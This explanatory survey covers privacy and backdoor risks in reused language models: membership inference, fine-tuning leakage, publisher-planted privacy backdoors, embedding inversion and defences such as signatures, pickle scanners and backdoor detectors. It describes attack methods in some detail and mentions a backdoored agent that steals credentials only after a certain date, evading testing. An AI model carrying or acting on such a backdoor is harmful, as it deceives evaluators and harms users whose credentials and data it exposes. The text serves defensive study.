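Membership inference has performed poorly on the pretraining data of LLMs. Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They took the non-members from the Pile's test set, so both groups came from the same sources. AUC was below 0.6 for every source except code. For articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, the best attack on the largest model reached 0.56.

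They give two main reasons. An LLM usually reads its enormous training set only about once, so most documents leave only a faint trace, and new documents overlap heavily with old ones. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the PubMed Central non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data. Duan and colleagues traced some earlier successes to non-members that were newer than the members, so the attack could succeed by detecting a document's age. Xin and colleagues' main experiment has a similar weakness.

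Stronger attacks do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models, as Abascal and colleagues did for images, and attacked language models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attacks worked, but AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on LLMs only when the attacker combines evidence from many documents.

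These weak results offer a hospital little reassurance. Its training set is far smaller than the Pile, and its developers may train on it several times. Duan and colleagues found that attacks became more successful as the number of passes increased. A hospital also holds many notes about each patient, which an attacker can combine as evidence.

A failed membership test doesn't prove that a model won't reveal private information. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training documents, the attacks confidently classified the altered versions as not part of the training data. A medical note altered this way may still contain the same diagnosis.

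### Looking for patients in clinical BERT models

The best-known attempt to recover patient information from a clinical encoder mostly failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained several BERT models on MIMIC-III, adding invented names because the database has no real ones. They then tried to recover the conditions of the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in the notes.

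In one test, researchers gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition, then ranked conditions by how well they fitted. The basic model distinguished conditions the patient had from those they didn't with an AUC of 0.61. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the name, gave an AUC of 0.93. Putting the patient's name before every sentence in the training notes made almost no difference.

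The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's embeddings to predict whether a patient had a condition. It scored 0.92 when the input included the patient's name and 0.93 when it didn't, so the name didn't help. They trained another classifier to identify which patients' names had appeared in the training notes. Its AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for ordinary BERT, which hadn't been trained on the notes.

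The least reassuring result came from 500,000 text samples that Lehman and colleagues generated with the model. Of the sentences that named a patient, 23.5% also mentioned one of that patient's conditions, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. The model may have memorised details about some patients, or it may just have learned which conditions are common in intensive care. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

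They do not claim that such models are safe, because only 0.3% of sentences in the notes contained a patient's last name, their attacks were simple, and they tested no models designed to generate text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, found that BERT-type clinical models leaked less than GPT-type ones, and smaller models less than larger ones.

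A better attack soon changed the picture for membership. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the models that Lehman and colleagues had trained. Earlier attacks looked only at how well the model predicted a passage. This works badly because any medical model predicts a routine sentence well and an unusual one badly. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore compared the clinical model with a reference model trained on PubMed text:

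*L*(*s*) = log( *p*<sub>reference</sub>(*s*) / *p*<sub>clinical</sub>(*s*) )

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability that a model gives to passage *s*. A low *L* means that the clinical model gives the passage a much higher probability than the reference model does, which suggests that the clinical model was trained on it.

This raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.90. The non-members were unused notes from the same database, so a difference in style probably does not explain the result. When the researchers combined all of a patient's notes, AUC reached 0.99. They could therefore tell whose notes the models had been trained on, even though the same models had not linked names to diseases.

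The attack would be less precise in practice than in the experiment. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, it caught 79% of members. If only 100 of an attacker's 10,000 passages were members, it would flag 79 members and 990 non-members, so about 7% of its flags would be right. The attacker must also have the notes already. The attack uses the model's predictions of hidden words, which a classifier built on the encoder normally doesn't provide. It is therefore mainly a threat to people whose notes were used to train a published encoder, and less of a threat if the encoder is private and sits behind a classifier.

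### Appointment details and a newer clinical model

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found much more serious leakage from a text-generating model. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names and other identifying details.

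The researchers then acted as attackers who knew different amounts about a patient. They asked the model to write a note about the patient and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. The table shows the AUC for separating patients who had a diagnosis from those who didn't.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
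| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The details in the last row appear on an ordinary appointment reminder, which a relative or billing clerk might see. Given those details, the model copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. These outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, although the attacker knew about only one visit.

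To check that the model wasn't guessing from general patterns, Ronaghi and colleagues repeated the test on patients who were not in the training data but were similar in age, sex and number of notes. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, and the gap for HIV was 0.32. With only the information in the first three rows, the gap was at most 0.02. The model had therefore memorised diagnoses, but the attacker needed the appointment details to extract them.

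The harm is smaller than the amount of copied text suggests, because 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. But doctors often paste text from one visit's note into the next, which gives a model several chances to memorise the same private detail.

Other features of the experiment make the leak look larger or more reliable than it might be elsewhere. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses. The AUC figures count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis being tested. For HIV and abortion, only about a third of outputs did, so an attacker would often get no answer. The researchers also didn't adapt the model further. They expect that training it as a chat assistant could suppress the copying or make the model more likely to answer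 questions about patients. Until someone tests this, a clinic that receives such a model should assume that it still contains other people's records.

### What removing names changes

ClinicalBERT's developers trained it on notes without real names, so it can't reveal patients' names from those notes. This protects patients far better than relying on a model to forget names it has read. De-identification would also remove the names and dates used to extract records in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment, so that attack would probably work much less well. Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that their results may overstate the risk for de-identified notes.

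Software that removes names still misses some of them, and Ronaghi and colleagues cite evidence that it works less well for some demographic groups. A note may also mention a patient's job, town and family, which together can identify the patient. Membership inference doesn't require a name if the attacker has the text of the note.

Records without free text carry a similar risk. Some medical models train on lists of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a combination of these events can be distinctive enough to identify a patient. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's record or learned general medical patterns. If it correctly predicts that a person with diabetes will receive insulin, it may only be describing normal care.

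In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) developed tests to separate the two by examining both a model's embeddings and the records it generates. They pay particular attention to vulnerable groups of patients, because low average leakage can hide serious leakage for a few people. For example, a patient with a rare disease may be easy to recognise even when almost everyone else in the dataset is protected.

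Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes. They also point out that it is inconsistent to usually require researchers to complete training before they can read MIMIC's de-identified notes, but let anyone download a model trained on them.

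## Leaks of the adopting organisation's own data

The choice of source model can also affect the secrecy of the organisation's own data, even though that data was not used to pretrain the model. Someone who compares an adapted model with its public source may be able to tell which documents the organisation trained it on. A malicious publisher can alter the source model so that models later trained from it leak more of their training data. If the organisation uses an encoder to build a search index, someone who steals the stored embeddings may be able to turn them back into text.

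A hypothetical law firm fine-tunes an open-weight LLM on 1,000 client files so that the model drafts letters in the firm's style. The firm also runs all its files through an encoder and stores the embeddings in an index that its lawyers can search. None of the experiments below used a real firm's files.

Just learning that a document was in a law firm's fine-tuning data can reveal something confidential about a client. For example, an outsider might have a draft letter about a secret takeover but not know who is advising the bidder. If they learn that the letter was among the firm's fine-tuning files, they can infer that the firm is probably involved. Revealing the firm's involvement could breach the confidentiality that lawyers owe their clients.

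### Using the source model as a reference

Mireshghallah and colleagues' attack on clinical encoders used a reference model trained on other medical text. An attacker can do better against the law firm because the exact model the firm started from is public.

Suppose the average loss on the takeover letter is 2.9 in the source model and 2.3 in the adapted one, while the loss on a routine covering letter goes from 1.5 to 1.4. An attacker who sees only the adapted model would pick the covering letter as more likely to have been in the training data, because its loss is lower. An attacker who compares the two models would pick the takeover letter, because its loss fell by 0.6 instead of 0.1.

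*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to models fine-tuned with LoRA. Some earlier studies had suggested that LoRA protects its training data because it trains so few weights. *LoRA-Leak* tested fifteen attacks, some with the source model as a reference and some without. The table shows the best AUC for each kind of attack against Llama-2-7B after three fine-tuning passes through the data.

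| Fine-tuning data | Without the source model | With the source model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

The source model was a better reference than the ones the researchers built, and it took no extra work to create. After ten passes, the best attacks reached an AUC close to 1, but by then the models handled new text worse, so a careful developer would have stopped training sooner.

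These attackers had the adapted model's files and could inspect everything inside it, but they didn't need to know anything about the training data. At the law firm, a departing employee who copied the LoRA adapter would have this access, while a client who could only read the model's drafts would not. The adapter's description would normally name the source model. Ran and colleagues point out that the main hosted services don't report the loss on a user's own text either.

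### Picking out members among many files

Someone searching a large set of documents for the few that were in a model's training data needs a membership inference attack with very few false positives. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack designed for this situation. It uses only the tokens that the adapted model predicts wrongly. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to that token. The push is 0.9 when *p* is 0.1 but only 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, so training hardly changes the easy words. After training on a hard word, the model may still guess the wrong one, but it gives the right one a higher probability than the source model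 does.

For each wrongly predicted token *t*, the attacker computes

*δ*<sub>t</sub> = log *p*<sub>adapted</sub>(*t*) − log *p*<sub>source</sub>(*t*)

and then divides the sum of all the rises by the sum of all the falls. If the changes at four tokens are +0.8, +0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, the rises add up to 1.5 and the falls to 0.3, which gives a score of 5. A letter that the firm never used might have changes of +0.3, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, and a score of 1. The attacker runs the text through each model once and doesn't have to train anything.

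The main test used GPT-2, fully fine-tuned on 10,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for the best earlier attack.

Suppose an outsider has 100,000 candidate files, including the 1,000 that the law firm used. If the rates from the Wikipedia test applied, the outsider would get these results:

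| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| EZ-MIA | 140 | 99 | 59% |

Most of EZ-MIA's flags would be correct, whereas more than five in six of the earlier attack's flags would be wrong. EZ-MIA would still miss 860 of the 1,000 files.

A law firm's files are not much like Wikipedia, and results on other text varied widely. The closest match in the study is probably a set of e-mails from the energy company Enron. EZ-MIA detected only 1.7% to 3.4% of members in this set, even at the higher false alarm rate of 1%. At the top of that range, the outsider would flag 34 members and 990 non-members, so only about 3% of the flags would be correct. The detection rate at the same false alarm rate reached 46.4% for one model on abstracts of biomedical papers.

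The model with the 3.4% result had an AUC of 0.87, which suggests a serious leak. Repetition may explain the gap between the two figures. If a few non-member e-mails are nearly identical to members, they will score just as high, and the attacker has to set a very strict threshold to exclude them. Legal files also contain many standard clauses and repeated letters, so they may be similarly hard to tell apart, although a distinctive letter about a takeover would not get this protection.

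### Full fine-tuning leaks more than LoRA

How the firm fine-tunes the model can matter more than which attack it faces. Ilić and colleagues trained three models on the same kind of news articles with both fine-tuning methods. The table gives the share of members that EZ-MIA detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
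| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA still found 98.1% of members in the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, compared with 4.3% in the LoRA version. In the law firm example, it would correctly flag 981 members with full fine-tuning and 43 with LoRA, with 99 false flags in each case.

Some of this difference may come from how much the models learned. The two larger models were trained with the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for both methods, but developers often choose a higher one for LoRA. A LoRA model that had learned the news articles as thoroughly as its counterpart might leak more. The gap also narrows as models grow, and the largest one tested had only 7 billion parameters.

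Ran and colleagues and Ilić and colleagues report compatible measurements, although they seem to disagree about whether LoRA protects its training data. The LoRA version of Llama-2 trained on Wikipedia text had an AUC of 0.771, almost the same as the 0.775 for medical exam questions in *LoRA-Leak*. At that AUC, EZ-MIA caught 9.4% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. This is a real leak, but an outsider would struggle to use it on many files at once. It is more useful to someone who already suspects that a particular document is in the training data.

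Training passages were also harder to detect when there were more of them. In a test with LoRA on a small Qwen model, AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 passages to 0.724 with 250,000. A firm with 1,000 files is therefore at higher risk, although its files would be much longer than the 128-token passages in that test. Shorter training only partly reduces the risk. After a single pass over the data, EZ-MIA detected 54% of training-set members in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL at a false alarm rate of 1%.

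Some simple precautions reduce leakage. Ran and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one detail. A very high dropout rate reduced the best AUC by as much as 0.154 and had little effect on the model's performance. Leaving the most leak-prone layers out of the LoRA training reduced the AUC by 0.121 to 0.145, but made the model somewhat worse at medical questions. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made no difference.

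### Source models that store training records

In all the attacks so far, nobody has tampered with the source model. A malicious publisher who does so can make the leak much worse without seeing the firm's files.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models so that fine-tuning wrote individual training records into the weights. The method works because, when a unit in a neural network responds to an input, the next training step changes each of the unit's weights in proportion to the matching number in that input. If part of the input is (2, 5), for example, the step might change the two matching weights by 0.2 and 0.5 and the unit's constant term by 0.1. Dividing the first two changes by the third recovers 2 and 5.

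In an ordinary model, thousands of later training steps blur this record beyond recovery. The altered model contains units that respond to very few inputs. Capturing its first input normally switches a unit off for the rest of training, so its weights hardly change again. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned model recovers the captured record by comparing these weights with those in the published file.

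In tests on BERT and an image model, the researchers reconstructed dozens of training examples. BERT had been trained to sort short questions by type, and some of the recovered questions were almost perfect, with only a few stray words at the end. If a law firm fine-tuned such a model to sort client e-mails and then gave the classifier to a software supplier, it could be handing over some of the e-mails too.

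The attack made models somewhat less accurate. It could also ruin the fine-tuning altogether if a unit failed to switch off, and the published results come from runs where this didn't happen. All the experiments used full fine-tuning for classification. LoRA would probably stop this version of the attack because it leaves the source weights fixed, so the units could not record anything, but the researchers didn't test this.

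The attacker also needs the fine-tuned weights to recover text. Feng and Tramèr recovered a training image from a small, simple model using only queries, in fewer than 10,000 attempts, but their attacker could feed the model any numbers. A text service accepts only words, so the method would be much harder to use against it.

### Source models that make membership easier to detect

An attacker who has only query access can still use an altered source model to improve membership inference. In a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has a list of records to look for. Before releasing a language model, the attacker trains it to memorise all of them. When the victim fine-tunes the model, the training reinforces any listed records in the victim's data, and the model gradually forgets the others. This widens the gap in probability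 that a membership attack relies on.

The attacker in *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) needs only text of the same kind as the victim's, such as other companies' e-mails, instead of such a list. The attacker trains the source model on this text first, so the model has already learned the general style when the victim starts fine-tuning. More of the fine-tuning then goes into memorising individual documents. For victims who stop training once the model is good enough, *PreCurious* also tests the opposite approach of making the source model worse, so that the victim has to train for longer and expose it to each document more often.

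The table shows the share of members detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Honest source | Altered source | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details mixed into Wikipedia text | Full | 4.9% | 87.4% | Wen, Marchyok and colleagues |
| Clinical notes with invented patients added | Full | 2.4% | 93.3% | Wen, Marchyok and colleagues |
| Personal details mixed into Wikipedia text | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% | Wen, Marchyok and colleagues |
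| Personal details mixed into Wikipedia text | LoRA on 4-bit weights | 1.6% | 4.9% | Wen, Marchyok and colleagues |
| Enron e-mails | LoRA | 3.1% | 17.4% | Liu, Cao and colleagues |

The records in the first four rows were planted for the experiment, and each set of personal details appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The Enron row is more realistic in that respect, but the researchers trained that model for twenty passes over the data, more than most developers would.

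The alterations are hard to notice. In the test with personal details and full fine-tuning, the models built on the altered and unaltered sources predicted ordinary text equally well. In the Enron test, the altered source produced the better model, so a firm choosing on performance would have picked the one that leaked more.

The harm can also spread beyond the attacker's list. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues found that their attack exposed similar records that they had not targeted, at a detection rate of 66.4%. (The paper prints this as 0.664%, but it gives the comparison figures in the same sentence the same way, so the percent sign is clearly a slip.)

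In the simplest version of *PreCurious*, the attacker trains a general model further on text from the victim's field, as an honest publisher of a "legal" language model would. Anyone can then download that model and use it as the reference. A well-meant legal model could therefore make a law firm's files easier to detect than a general-purpose model would. This is an inference from the method, since the researchers didn't test models from honest specialist publishers.

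### Differential privacy with an untrusted source

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical protection for fine-tuning data. The usual method limits how much each record can contribute to a training step, then adds noise. A smaller *ε* means more noise relative to that contribution.

Many organisations choose a high *ε* because the noise needed for a lower one makes the model worse. Feng and Tramèr cite a language model in commercial use that was trained with *ε* above 8. The formal guarantee at such values is very weak. With *ε* at 10 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it limits the share of training-set members an attacker can identify to about 2,200%, which is no limit because the share can't exceed 100%.

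Yet loose settings work well in tests with an honest source. In *LoRA-Leak*, *ε* = 10 reduced the best AUC from between 0.72 and 0.78 to between 0.52 and 0.54, close to guessing. Such results alone do not show that the guarantee is far too pessimistic or that *ε* = 10 is safe in practice.

That conclusion depends on the source model. In an unaltered model, a record's contribution is spread over a huge number of weights that other records also change, so it gets lost in the noise. Feng and Tramèr altered image classifiers so that one unit responded only to a single chosen record. Nearly all of that record's contribution then went to the same few weights at every training step, and no other record changed them. An attacker could query the finished model with the chosen record and check whether its output had shifted. The measured leak was close to the maximum that the guarantee allows.

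A simplified calculation shows how large this leak can be. Suppose training takes 400 steps, and at each one the chosen record moves a weight by 1 unit in the same direction, while the noise moves it by about 10 units in a random direction. At any single step, the noise hides the record's effect. Over the whole run, the record moves the weight by 400 units, while the noise partly cancels out and typically adds up to 10 × √400, or 200 units, half the record's effect.

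This amount of noise corresponds to an *ε* of about 10 with *δ* = 0.00001. The table compares the best possible attack at that setting with the best possible attack at *ε* = 1.

| Setting | AUC with an honest source, as measured in *LoRA-Leak* | Highest possible AUC with a corrupted source | Highest possible share of members caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 10 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.92 | 14% |
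| *ε* = 1 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.2% |

The two settings look almost equally safe with an honest source, but with a corrupted one, *ε* = 10 could let an attacker identify 14% of the targeted records, the same share that EZ-MIA identified in GPT-2 without differential privacy. This is consistent with the experiments in *PreCurious*, where the altered source raised AUC only from 0.521 to 0.548 at *ε* = 1.

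The corrupted-source attack has been shown only on image classifiers in which most of the weights stayed fixed, and it would probably be harder to build into a large language model. But the guarantee holds for any starting weights, even maliciously altered ones, so a firm that chooses a small *ε* doesn't have to guess how skilled the publisher was, as it would if it relied on the results of known attacks.

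A model trained with strict differential privacy may perform only slightly worse than one trained with a looser setting. When Ran and colleagues fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the loss on new questions was 0.950 without differential privacy, 1.090 with a loose setting (*ε* = 10) and 1.134 with a strict one (*ε* = 1). Most of the increase came from using differential privacy at all. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long, and they concluded that the method was impractical.

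Even a very strict differential privacy setting protects single records, not information that many records share. With *ε* at 0.05, Liu, Cao and colleagues still exposed three e-mail addresses from the Enron data. Their attacker had the unusual advantage of a copy of the fine-tuning data with only the addresses and phone numbers masked. The addresses may also have appeared in many e-mails or been easy to guess from people's names. A law firm faces the same problem because one client's name can appear in hundreds of files. If a client appears in 300 files and each file counts as one record, a guarantee of *ε* = 0.05 per record weakens to *ε* = 15 for the client as a whole.

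### Recovering text from a stolen index

The law firm's search index can leak even if no attacker accesses the fine-tuned model. Although an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, a stolen index can be useful without the documents because embedding is not encryption. Embedding uses no secret key, and an encoder gives the same passage practically the same embedding every time.

A thief who has the index and can run the encoder can test guesses about the indexed text. For example, if the thief expects a passage to state the sum for which a client would settle a case, they can embed the likely sentence with 500 different sums and compare the results with the stolen embeddings. If one guess is right word for word, the match will be almost exact. The thief can do this privately and without limit if the encoder is open-weight, and needs only an account with the same provider if it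 is hosted.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. Their method proposes a text, embeds it, compares the two embeddings and revises the text repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and it also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and enough access to the encoder to embed many other texts for training.

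Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, because an embedding has the same number of values whether it represents one sentence or a whole page. Short entries, such as e-mail subject lines and file names, are therefore the most exposed. Search tools often index passages of several hundred tokens, so a thief is more likely to get a rough version of a legal document than an exact copy. That could still reveal who the client is and what the dispute is about.

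Adding a little random noise to the embeddings makes recovery much less accurate and has a smaller effect on search. However, Morris and colleagues trained their recovery model on embeddings without noise. An attacker who knew about the defence might do better by training on noisy ones.

Keeping the encoder secret doesn't fully solve the problem either. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without access to the unknown encoder or examples of the same text embedded by both. The method works because different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. In almost any encoder, for example, letters about divorce will be close to each other and far from patent applications. The translated embeddings revealed enough to classify documents and infer sensitive details about them,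 though less than a thief could get by running the original encoder. To learn the translation, the attacker needs a large collection of embeddings, which a stolen index provides.

For the law firm, the index is probably a bigger risk than the fine-tuned model. It covers every file instead of 1,000, and a thief can use it to learn about documents they don't already have. Many search systems also store the text of each passage next to its embedding to display in the results, so anyone who steals such an index can read the privileged documents.

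## Checking, repairing and containing a reused model

No single test can show that a model is free of all these weaknesses, so an organisation that reuses one has to combine several partial defences. It can check who published the model, scan the files before opening them, search the weights for backdoors, repair what it finds, and limit what the finished system can do. Most of these steps require access to the model's files, so a hospital or school that uses a hosted service has to trust the provider to check the model and can only limit the damage within its own systems.

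### Who published the file

The simplest check is to compare a file's hash, or fingerprint, with the one its publisher posted. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If a publisher posts the hash of its encoder, a hospital can compute the hash of its own copy. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a match means that the hospital has the file the publisher described. This catches files that someone altered in transit, but not an attacker who controls the publisher's page and can replace both the file and the hash.

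A digital signature deals with that problem. The publisher keeps one key secret, gives everyone a matching public key, and computes

*s* = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

The hospital then checks the signature *s* against the public key and the hash of its own copy. An attacker who replaces the file can't produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

A valid signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed that exact file. The owners of the fake Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature with their own key, though it would not have been OpenAI's. A signature also doesn't show whether the key was stolen, a problem that Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes for keys extracted from secure chips. Most importantly, a signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. A malicious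 publisher can sign a backdoored encoder, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on data containing 250 poisoned documents.

A model bill of materials lists what went into a model. For a classifier like the one in Oxfordshire, it might contain these entries:

| Component | Supplier | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | Version, hash and pretraining data |
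| BioBERT | The dmis-lab account | Version, hash, source model and added data |
| ClinicalBERT | The first author's personal account | Version, hash, source model and added data |
| Loading software | Its developers | Version |
| Labels and final training run | The hospital | Date, data and settings |

If someone later found a backdoor in BioBERT, the hospital could search its bills of materials for every system derived from the model. Without these records, it would have to ask each supplier. However, the bills depend on what suppliers report, and a supplier may not know its own model's full history.

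*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. According to Help Net Security, the companies advise organisations to confirm a model's origin before testing it, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

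A hospital that accepts an unsigned model can still compute its hash on the day of approval and check it before each later installation. This would have caught the Mir2k attackers' change to their chat templates, but it wouldn't show that the original model was sound. Few developers seem to run similar checks, since Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of hash checks in public code.

### Scanning the files

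It is safest to use safetensors instead of pickle files, but that isn't always possible. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's restricted setting, protects the computer but can reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. The failures included 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested. YOLO is a family of object-detection models that a factory might use with its cameras.

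A scanner reads a model file without running it and reports anything suspicious. Existing scanners mainly check which functions a file imports, so they raise many false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%).

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, looks at how the file uses each function. It works through the pickle instructions in order and tracks what they would create, without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then extracts the security-relevant steps and assesses whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. This also exposes files that first change one of Python's lookup tables so that a harmless-looking code number refers to a dangerous function. ModelScan, another scanner, missed this trick every time.

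On a benchmark, DITTO detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven (0.7%) of the 959 harmless ones. With only 92 malicious models tested, the true miss rate could still be up to about 3%. These models also represent attacks the researchers already knew about, so a new kind of attack could be harder to detect.

Suppose that one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious and that DITTO and PickleScan both catch every malicious file. Among 10,000 files, each scanner would correctly flag 10, but DITTO would also raise about 70 false alarms and PickleScan about 2,500. An IT department could investigate the roughly 80 files DITTO flagged, but would probably start ignoring PickleScan's alarms because there would be too many to check.

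Even a perfect pickle scanner would miss a backdoor in the weights, and someone would still have to check the repository's other files. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey therefore pairs dependency scanning with sandboxed loaders, which open the files in an isolated environment where malicious code can't reach patient records or passwords.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Three recent methods are designed to find a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. Microsoft announced a scanner for text-generating models in February 2026, according to The Hacker News. The table's results for this scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, developed a method for pretrained models such as BERT that others will fine-tune. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks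 for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights.

| Method | What the defender needs | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 |
| Patronus | The weights and some clean text | 15 pretrained language models, on nine tasks | At least 98.3% |
| Khilar's method | The weights, a trusted source model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Two small text generators | 14 of 14 |

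The methods faced different backdoors in different models, so the percentages don't show which is best.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and Microsoft's scanner relies on this. It prompts the suspect model to produce memorised text, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would.

One sign is in the attention of a backdoored model, which processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt. Another is a sudden loss of randomness in the output, which entropy can measure:

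*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, *H* is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token to 97% and leaves the other three at 1% each, *H* falls to about 0.24 bits. A string that has this effect on many unrelated prompts is a strong candidate for a trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or approximate versions often activate the backdoor too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words the attackers had never used as triggers set off backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. This helps a defender search for a backdoor, but it also means that blocking one known phrase may not disable it.

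The table's figures for this scanner cover only backdoors with a fixed output, such as one stock sentence. A backdoor that makes the model write different faulty code for each request wouldn't reduce randomness in the same way. The scanner may also miss triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes others that respond to writing style.

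*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only this step of the scanner and used short samples, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording might not appear in text the model generates.

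The backdoored agent in *SilentCall* (2026) makes a credential-stealing call only when the system date is in 2026, so a company that tested it in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong.

#### Patronus

Patronus searches for words that move texts far from their usual embeddings and bring unrelated texts close together, as the planted string did in the hospital example when it sent every note to (3, 0). Because an attacker may have planted several triggers, it searches for several at once and favours candidates that each send texts to a different place.

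Zhao and colleagues measured these effects in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Different texts, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |

In the clean model, the trigger hardly mattered. In the backdoored one, it almost completely replaced the meaning of the text.

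The search repeatedly replaces words in a candidate trigger, using gradients to estimate which replacement would most strengthen the trigger's effect. Earlier methods looked for suspicious embeddings, but fine-tuning changes those. The trigger words stay the same, so a hospital can search the source model once and then check for them in the notes sent to its adapted model.

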